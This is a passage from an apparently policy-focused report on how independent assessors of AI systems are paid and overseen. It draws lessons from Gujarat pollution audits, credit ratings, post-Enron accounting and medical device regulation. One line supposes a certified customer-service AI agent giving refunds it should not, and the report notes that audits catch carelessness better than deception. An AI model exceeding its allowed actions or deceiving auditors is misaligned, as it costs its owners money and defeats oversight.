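The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% fall. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

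The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They risked the heaviest penalties if an auditor reported honestly. When the board found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, under 10% were. So accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

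### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the backchecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. When they added accuracy bonuses a year later, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. The backchecks may have helped too, since firms that had recently had one reported more accurately even at plants under the ordinary rules.

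Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor can win work by being known as lenient, even if someone checks the readings. An auditor assigned at random still has a reason to invent results if the fee does not cover the tests.

Gujarat nevertheless adopted only some of the reform. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board had not introduced on-site backchecks by 2019. Nobody gave 3ie a reason, but it suggests that the board lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors influenced the decision. The experiment's 81% is therefore weak evidence of how well the permanent system works.

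Officials in two other Indian states considered the scheme but kept their existing rules, under which plants certify themselves. India's national government, however, issued rules in August 2025 that provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique from Law and Other Things, argues that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

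The Gujarat result is the best evidence on who should pay an assessor, but pollution is easier to check than most properties of an AI system. Two competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same chimney. An AI model's score depends on the harness as well as the model, and an auditor's opinion of a company's safety culture is even harder to reproduce. Assessors of AI systems could most easily copy the backchecks for tests with a fixed harness and scoring rule.

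### Credit ratings and a third competitor

A credit rating is a grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a bond. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. Some pension funds are allowed to buy only bonds with an "investment-grade" rating, so a good grade lowers the borrower's borrowing costs. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many securities backed by risky American home loans, and these securities then lost much of their value.

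Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link such errors to the agencies' commercial interests. At one agency, the team that monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the team that rated them for clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

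Many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could check whether its two established rivals, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), behaved differently where competition had increased more.

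As Fitch gained market share, the established agencies' ratings rose and explained less of the variation in the yields investors demanded on bonds. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment-grade where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

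Company accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as they did elsewhere, so the explanation is less likely to be that default was harder to predict in those industries. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less to lose by being lenient.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, corrected for unobserved differences between industries and, in contrast to earlier work, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also allowed for fixed differences between industries, so the result seems to depend on how the correction is made. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government bonds, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market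 share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

### Would more AI assessors mean better assessments?

The evidence is a good reason not to expect competition alone to raise quality, though it does not show that competition always lowers it. In the earlier example, a new competitor might raise the chance of losing an offended client from 50% to 80%. Honesty would then cost the assessor $1.6 million, and exposure would have to cost $32 million to outweigh that loss. The assessor's reputation might also be worth less, because a more crowded market offers smaller future profits.

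AI assessors may be more vulnerable than rating agencies because they have so few potential clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord. An assessor that earned equal fees from five of them would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left, while a rating agency with thousands of clients would lose very little revenue if an ordinary client left.

Reputation also works slowly when failures are rare. Investors may wait years to learn whether a bond rating was right, and people may never learn whether an assessor correctly judged the risk of a catastrophe. Evidence comes sooner for everyday products. If a certified customer-service agent starts giving refunds it shouldn't, its owner will soon notice and question the assessor's work.

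A report's readers may not demand accuracy either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a speaker who complained that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because borrowers want high ratings and investors who already own a bond do not want a downgrade. Similarly, a hospital that has spent a year installing a hiring tool may not want it to lose its certificate.

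Limiting the number of assessors would not solve the problem. Duflo and colleagues point out that even highly concentrated markets in the United States have not produced reliable reports without supervision. Changing who chooses the assessor would help more. If a fund, an insurer or a group of hospitals made the choice, assessors could win business by being known for finding faults. Even in Gujarat's ordinary market, some evidence suggested that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

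### Accounting after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting, such as bookkeeping and financial system design, to the public companies they audit. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, a choice no longer left to the managers whose accounts are examined. The partner in charge of the audit must hand it over to a colleague after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them.

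Congress left companies paying for their own audits. It also did not require them to change audit firms, although three former chairmen of the securities regulator had testified in favour of such a requirement. Koivula and Tlaie want AI assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of British listed companies must. Rotation would limit how attached an assessor becomes to one client, but the client could still replace one lenient assessor with another, as plants in Gujarat could when they had to change audit firms after three years.

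The PCAOB reviews a selection of each firm's audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Its best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

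The Big Four accounting firms' deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. It fell again to 8% in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Deloitte and EY had rates of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. Two other large firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34% and 33%. Faults were much more common in audits of brokerage firms, affecting 66% of those inspected, down from more than 75% a year earlier (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

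A lower deficiency rate can mean that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become less strict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 17%, and calls the PCAOB "strangely silent" about why the actual rate was so much lower. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October report in which the board's staff found improvement across a broad range of firms. But the deficiency rate comes from the inspectors whose strictness is in doubt, so independent experts would have to re-examine some of the audits to settle the question.

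Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed enforcement actions against auditors in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five afterwards. The earlier actions accounted for over 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties. Ellis (2026) calls the board "defanged" and reports that the Trump administration has replaced its leadership and that its budget has shrunk. Cohn's (2026) *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* reports that the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 and plans to overhaul the inspections and a new standard for audit firms' own quality control, which takes effect on 15 December.

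Brundage and colleagues want AI to have a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history shows that a government can weaken such a body without abolishing it, though this does not refute the proposal. Publishing a record of each inspection, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat part of the work, would at least make a decline easier to notice. Brundage and colleagues also warn that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. AI audits designed the same way would be better at finding carelessness than deception.

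### Five ways to pay for an AI assessment

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | The developer | Fast, with willing access | The assessor may soften findings to keep the client |
| Pooled levy | An independent fund | No single developer controls the fee | Developers may gain influence over the fund |
| Random assignment | A draw among qualified assessors | The developer cannot shop for leniency | The draw may pick someone without the right expertise |
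| Insurer pays | The insurer | The payer loses money if the test misses a fault | The insurer cares only about harms that lead to claims |
| State pays | A public agency | No commercial tie to the developer | Budgets and priorities change with the government |

These designs can overlap, as they did in Gujarat, where auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of them for AI because there is so little evidence, but they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers.

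Koivula and Tlaie offer the most detailed proposal for a pooled levy. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would be used to select and pay the assessors. At the spending levels they used in 2025, a large company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would cover at least sixteen basic audits, based on cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

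Under one proposal, the developers' Frontier Model Forum could start an assessment fund and an independent non-profit could run it. If the fund were voluntary, a company that disliked its findings could still put pressure on it by ending contributions. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but not political pressure. The PCAOB, for example, is funded by a levy on public companies and brokers, but the securities regulator has to approve its budget.

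Random assignment requires several assessors competent to do the same job. If only two laboratories can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, choosing between them at random adds little. The assigned laboratory would still be more independent if the developer could not dismiss it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where they need time to learn a client's business. Assessors of frontier AI probably need that time too.

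Insurers are unlikely to pay for tests of catastrophic risks, which they could not fully cover. A government can fund those tests, along with tests for harms that no customer would pay to investigate. But when the state pays, one organisation decides which developers to examine, so a government that wanted to protect a national champion could quietly examine others instead.

### What California's payment rule prevents

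California's SB 813 allows developers to pay the organizations that assess them. According to the text on GovBuddy, an independent verification organization may charge "reasonable market rates" but may not accept terms that "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". The state agency must consider this rule when deciding which organizations to designate.

The rule prevents a developer from paying only for a pass, but the developer can still pay the full fee for a critical report and hire another assessor the next year. In the earlier example, the whole $1 million that the assessor lost by being honest was future business. A minimum contract of several years, which the developer could end only with the agency's approval, would address that loss more directly.

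The timing of payment also matters. In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with credit rating agencies that borrowers would pay up front, so an agency would earn something even if the borrower disliked the result. An AI developer could likewise pay the whole fee before testing starts. Gujarat's accuracy bonuses are consistent with this approach because they depended on whether an auditor's reading matched a second measurement, not on whether the plant passed.

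### The case for letting the company pay

A developer can hire an assessor as soon as it has a model to test, without waiting for a public agency to find money and run a tender. It knows which specialists it needs, and it has a reason to help an assessor it has chosen. A company that resents an imposed assessor can send documents late, interpret requests narrowly and make its engineers hard to reach. Company fees can also support a very large profession, as they do in accounting, whereas charities and governments currently fund much of the testing of frontier AI. It is also arguably fair for the developer to pay for the checking, since it profits from the product.

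An assessor still depends on a developer that controls access, even if someone else pays. METR accepted free credits but no fee for its investigation at OpenAI, and it still worried about its relations with developers. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors may avoid damaging findings because they want access to the next model. Even generous public funding could leave this pressure unchanged, but a legal right to examine certain models and records would reduce it.

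However, most of the advantages of company payment remain when the company does not control the assessor. Gujarat's plants still pay for their audits, but they no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. Similarly, an AI developer could pay an assessor that a public body had selected from a list of specialists. This would take longer than hiring a firm directly, but the public body could make the selection months before a release. The developer would have less reason to cooperate, so the law would need to set deadlines for providing access and penalties for missing them.

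Where developers do choose their assessors, backchecks would make leniency riskier. If a second assessor repeated a random 20% of the tests, a single false result would go unnoticed 80% of the time, but ten would all go unnoticed only about 11% of the time. In the earlier example, raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 20% would reduce the loss needed to keep the assessor honest from $20 million to $5 million.

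Repeating a fifth of the tests would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of the basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, if it cost a fifth as much as the original audit. The developer would also have to keep the tested version of the model available until the second assessor finished. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a different score came from a careless assessor or a changed model.

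## Medicine: trials, devices and products that change

A second measurement can expose an assessor who reports a false result, but it does not help if a developer decides what counts as success after seeing the data. Medical researchers faced that problem long before AI developers did, and they now have to name in advance the outcome that will decide a trial. Medical regulators have also dealt with private certifiers who never examined the product, and with makers who keep changing their products after approval.

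### Naming the outcome before the test

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to a larger group of patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the treatment.

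Even in a phase 3 trial, researchers can choose which outcomes to measure. For a heart drug, they can count deaths, heart attacks or strokes, measure blood pressure, or combine several of these. If the drug does nothing, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit at the usual threshold. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one does is 22%. A researcher who picks the outcome after seeing the results can therefore report success for a useless drug, much as an AI developer can publish only its best variant's score.

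Registration is meant to prevent this. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers state a trial's purpose, design and primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. Major medical journals later made registration a condition of publication.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared results before and after this change. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

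The best evidence that registration mattered comes from outcomes other than each trial's main one. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related measure improved significantly. If researchers could have chosen one of those as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) would have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. About 60% of the trials in each group used a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Companies helped fund or supply 23 of the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Better routine care is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a new treatment has less room to help patients who are already doing well. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

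Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. The study's table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. It probably contributed, but these trials cannot show by how much.

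An outcome named in advance can also be the wrong one. One of the earlier trials, CAST, tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs steadied the heart and would have succeeded in a trial that measured only heart rhythm. But CAST's primary outcome was death or cardiac arrest, and patients who took the drugs died more often.

### Registering an AI evaluation

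In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) call for developers to register every evaluation of AI used on patients, with a public protocol and analysis plan. For AI in general, an entry would need to name the model version, harness, number of attempts, scoring rule and pass mark. It should also state how many variants the developer will test and commit the developer to publishing the result, good or bad. To keep the questions secret, the tester could register a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that anyone who later receives the file can recompute to check that it is unchanged.

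A drug company cannot run a phase 3 trial quickly and in secret, but an AI developer can run most benchmarks in hours. The developer could try a test privately and register it only once it knew its model would pass. Registration is therefore most useful when someone else holds the questions or when the test is slow and expensive, as trials with real users are.

The hospital could run such a trial of its hiring tool. It would assign applications at random to the tool or to its recruiters, and register in advance that the main outcome is the share of recruited nurses who pass probation. If the tool only made hiring faster, the seller could report that, but not as the trial's main result. The hospital could label any unexpected findings exploratory and test them again on new cases.

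### The certifier and the breast implants

In Europe, private organizations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk medical devices, and the maker chooses and pays the one that certifies its device. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified the quality system under which PIP made breast implants. PIP's approved design specified medical-grade silicone, but the company filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. By the time the fraud came to light in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

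TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from the inspectors. The certifier neither tested implants nor examined the company's purchase records. Comparing those records with sales might have been enough to reveal the substitution. For example, a company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, the other 20 must have come from somewhere else.

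Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland. A court in Frankenthal ruled in 2013 that the certifier had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, according to CMS (2017), a law firm. Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. It had to act only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) notes that the court saw protecting patients as the purpose of the notified body's role, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages.

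French courts were harsher on the certifier. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court overturned that ruling, but in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found the certifier negligent.

A duty that begins only when evidence appears is weak, because a certifier that does not examine the product is unlikely to find any. An AI certifier with the same duties could inspect a developer's procedures for ten years without running the model or looking at the company's computing records.

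### Stricter rules and a queue

The PIP case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device laws, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Under the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, notified bodies had to audit makers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During unannounced visits, they had to test a sample of the devices or of the production line's output, which could have exposed PIP's silicone.

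The regulation also required every notified body to apply for a new designation under stricter criteria. Makers needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for years, and much medical software that they had previously assessed themselves now needed assessment by a notified body. Demand for assessments therefore rose, but when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about twenty bodies held the new designation, fewer than half as many as under the old rules. By October 2022 makers had filed some 8,000 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates.

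The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Legislators feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed, and in March 2023 they extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided that makers applied in time. The reform had been prompted by a certificate that failed to protect patients, but thousands of certificates from the same system stayed valid for several more years. Staggered deadlines from the start would have directed the scarce assessors to the riskiest devices first.

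### Approving changes before they happen

In the United States, a maker that significantly changes a medical device usually has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for another review. This is a heavy burden for makers of software that improves with each round of training. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version issued August 2025) describes how these plans should work for AI.

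1. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on new data or supporting another brand of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol will control the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If problems with the plan remain, it can authorise the device without it.
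5. After the sale, the maker retrains and tests the device under the protocol. If the new version passes, the maker releases it, updates the labelling and keeps the records, with no new review.
6. If the new version fails, or the maker wants a significant change outside the plan, it will probably have to make a new submission.

A maker that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a few specific changes, each with its own test. It will consider plans for software that updates itself, preferably with clear limits on how far the software may change.

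One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads chest X-rays and flags those with misplaced feeding tubes for a radiologist to look at first. Suppose, using invented figures, that the original version finds 85% of misplaced tubes. Under the plan, the maker may release a retrained version if a test shows with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90%, without more false alarms. In a test on 300 X-rays with misplaced tubes, the new version finds 276, or 92%. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the true rate could be as low as 89%, and the version fails. With the same 92% on 1,200 such X-rays, the margin would be about 1.5 points, and the version would pass. The plan should fix the size of the test, because otherwise the maker could keep adding X-rays until the version passed.

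Suppose the maker uses the same X-rays to train the software to spot collapsed lungs, and the software does so just as accurately. In the FDA's example, the maker cannot add that function without a new submission, because the plan covers only feeding tubes.

In another example, software that warns of a patient's deterioration may lose a little sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms, but the maker has to compare each new version with the original device. If the permitted loss were two percentage points and the maker compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points even though each one passed its test. Under a similar rule set by Congress, a rival that seeks clearance by comparison with an updated device normally has to use the version from before the updates.

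The EU's AI Act also does not count planned changes as a "substantial modification", but the seller of a hiring tool approves its own plan, while a medical device maker needs the FDA to agree to its plan. The American procedure is therefore a much better model for anyone who has to rely on the result.

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans for AI so far. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The FDA's list contained 1,080 radiology submissions in all. The plans' public summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness. None described continuous performance monitoring or how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining. The makers may have given the FDA these details privately, but a hospital could not check them.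 The study also found discrepancies between the FDA's database and its individual summaries for 9 of the 34 devices.

### What clearance shows about an AI device

The FDA had listed 1,614 authorised AI devices by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). MedTech Dive counts 331 authorisations in 2025, the most in any year. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may itself have reached the market the same way. In 2026 the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from this review, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*).

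Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial. Of these, 12 had posted results, and only 3 had a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. In 28 of the 34 trials, the primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute measure for patients' health.

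These figures do not mean that makers skipped testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the devices it reviewed had undergone an analysis of existing clinical data and 8.6% a formal trial, while 22.8% reported no clinical testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues may also have missed trials, because they relied heavily on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries. Some devices hardly need a trial that counts deaths. Doctors already know that a misplaced feeding tube is dangerous, so a tool that reliably finds one sooner is probably useful. The lack of trials is more serious for software that predicts a patient's risk, because the benefit depends on whether staff act on the prediction and whether their action helps.

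Clearance also does not establish that competing products give comparable results, according to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries. A patient could appear to get better or worse only because the hospital had changed supplier.

### Harms that appear after the sale

Some harms are too rare for trials to find. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure shows only that the drug probably causes it in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a trial of that size will probably have no cases, but about 100 in a million users will develop liver failure.

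Other harms appear late because the patients in a trial differ from those who later use the product. Of the 12 heart-device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 42% excluded pregnant women, although a hospital may well use the devices on them in an emergency. With AI, harms may also appear late because a hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images, its mix of patients changes, or its staff begin to trust the software and check it less carefully.

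The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. At those rates, if 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would raise alerts for 180 patients, only 23 of whom had sepsis, and miss the other 47 who had it.

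Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite an analysis of 950 authorised AI devices, which linked 6% of them to recalls. Nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance. Longer testing before sale could often have caught faults that surface so soon, so monitoring should not become an excuse for testing less.

Device makers must report serious incidents to the FDA, which publishes many of the reports in a database. This works reasonably well for obvious failures such as a broken pump. But when software misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and the diagnosis may come years later at another hospital, so the error may go unreported. A count of reports also means little without the number of uses, since fifty errors in a thousand scans call for a different response than fifty in ten million. The FDA therefore suggests that change control plans explain how the maker will track misdiagnoses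 that do not qualify as reportable incidents and detect worse results in particular groups of patients, and when it will return devices to an earlier version. AI providers outside medicine could adopt all of these measures, and returning to an earlier version is far easier with software than with an implant.

### Products without a stated use

These methods depend on a product having a stated use. A maker can choose a trial's primary outcome because it has said what the drug or device is for, and the FDA can judge in advance whether a change stays within that purpose. A general-purpose chatbot writes letters, checks computer code and answers medical questions for the same customer. No single outcome would show whether it works, and a new version may improve at one task and get worse at another.

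The maker of a general-purpose model also cannot prevent people from using a new ability by leaving it off the label. In the FDA's patient monitor example, the retrained software can unexpectedly predict deterioration before it begins, and the maker must resubmit the device before advertising that ability. If a new chatbot is better at finding security flaws, users will discover and exploit the ability even if the developer never mentions it. A trial that followed only those users, as a drug trial follows its patients, would miss the harm to the people they attack.

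Drug trials are also slow. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a device's software may be obsolete by the time its trial ends, and general-purpose models change faster still. The FDA has not settled how to treat medical devices built on generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards, and noted that they may pose risks that other AI devices do not (FDA, 2026).

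An organisation can still apply medicine's methods to one use of a general model. A hospital that wants a chatbot to summarise patients' records could register a main outcome in advance, such as the number of missed allergies per 1,000 summaries, compare the chatbot's summaries with those its doctors write, and keep counting missed allergies after every update. The result would not apply to other tasks staff give the chatbot.

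## Who has to change what they do, and whether there are enough assessors

Registered trials, repeat measurements and yearly audits all need skilled people, and many of those who understand the most capable AI models work for the companies that build them. The White House accord and the Illinois Act nevertheless call for outside auditors. Organisations that test, insure or use AI will also have to change how they work, in some cases by a legal deadline and in others only if a customer insists.

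### What has to change in practice

Developers have to make commitments that an outsider can check, and keep records that show whether they met them. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, several companies' frameworks contain commitments too vague for an auditor to catch a company breaking, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The law firm Cooley explains that Illinois will also require large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies of this size can easily afford a basic audit, which might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They may worry more about lawsuits, because a critical audit report can become evidence against them.

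A company that deploys AI, such as the hospital with its hiring tool, has to record which version it uses, test it on its own vacancies and have the contract require the vendor to notify it of changes. Discrimination claims like those against Workday give it a reason to do this. The work mainly takes staff time.

No law makes benchmark authors change what they do, but users can abandon a benchmark, as OpenAI did twice with coding tests. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complains that many evaluations ignore how much a model's responses vary. Measuring that variation takes repeated runs. Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 Erdős problems allowed a budget of $300 per problem, so one run could cost $20,400 per system, and five runs $102,000.

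Evaluation groups have to decide whether they want to be auditors. METR once wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. In 2026 it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and it also lists an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. This more formal role has drawn attention to personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Evaluation groups can easily publish such ties, but a long waiting period between working for a developer and auditing it would reduce the number of people they could recruit.

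Accounting and certification firms know how to check a company against written criteria, but they need people who can judge a test of a frontier model. The AICPA and AIUC now offer customers a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this promising, though Desai's firm sells such services. Customers and the Illinois Act are pushing firms in this direction. These firms will have to pay for scarce engineers and stop consulting for companies they audit.

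European standards bodies have to finish both tests for products and procedures for companies before the AI Act's fixed dates. In the United States, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is NIST's voluntary one from 2023, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Writing a standard mainly takes experts' time. AI companies supply much of that time, along with their own views on what the standard should require.

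Regulators have to check some of the reports they receive instead of just filing them, which takes technical staff. Insurers have to ask for results about the product they are covering and base their prices on those results. Large claims would force insurers to do this, but any insurer that waits for those claims will have to pay them.

### Dates from December 2026 to August 2028

| Date | Where | What begins or falls due | Binding? |
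|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Yes |
| 31 December 2026 | US | Accord signatories form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls | No |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois | The Act takes effect, including its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
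| 31 January 2027 | US | Signatories have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting | No |
| 2 August 2027 | EU | The Commission specifies where product laws replace AI Act requirements | Yes, for the Commission |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | Duties for hiring, credit scoring and most other listed high-risk uses | Yes |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | Large developers must publish frameworks and retain an auditor every year | Yes |
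| 1 January 2028 | California | The state agency decides how to designate IVOs | Yes, for the agency |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Yes |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models already apply, but Congress has not created a federal audit duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of the largest developers. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass before the new Congress begins.

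The voluntary American promises are due a year before the binding audits, so the signatories could use 2027 to rehearse. However, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports a December White House statement that the auditor will "monitor model safety", whereas the accord had described an auditor who checks whether the company's controls work. Monitoring a model takes machine-learning engineers, while checking controls is closer to what accountants do, so a company that hires for one job may have to hire again for the other.

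### A profession that does not exist

Before Illinois passed SB 315, the technology trade association NetChoice argued that nobody could comply with it. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice objected that frontier AI safety had no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet developers would face penalties of up to $3 million. It wanted the audit duty removed, or delayed until a study had shown that auditors could do the work.

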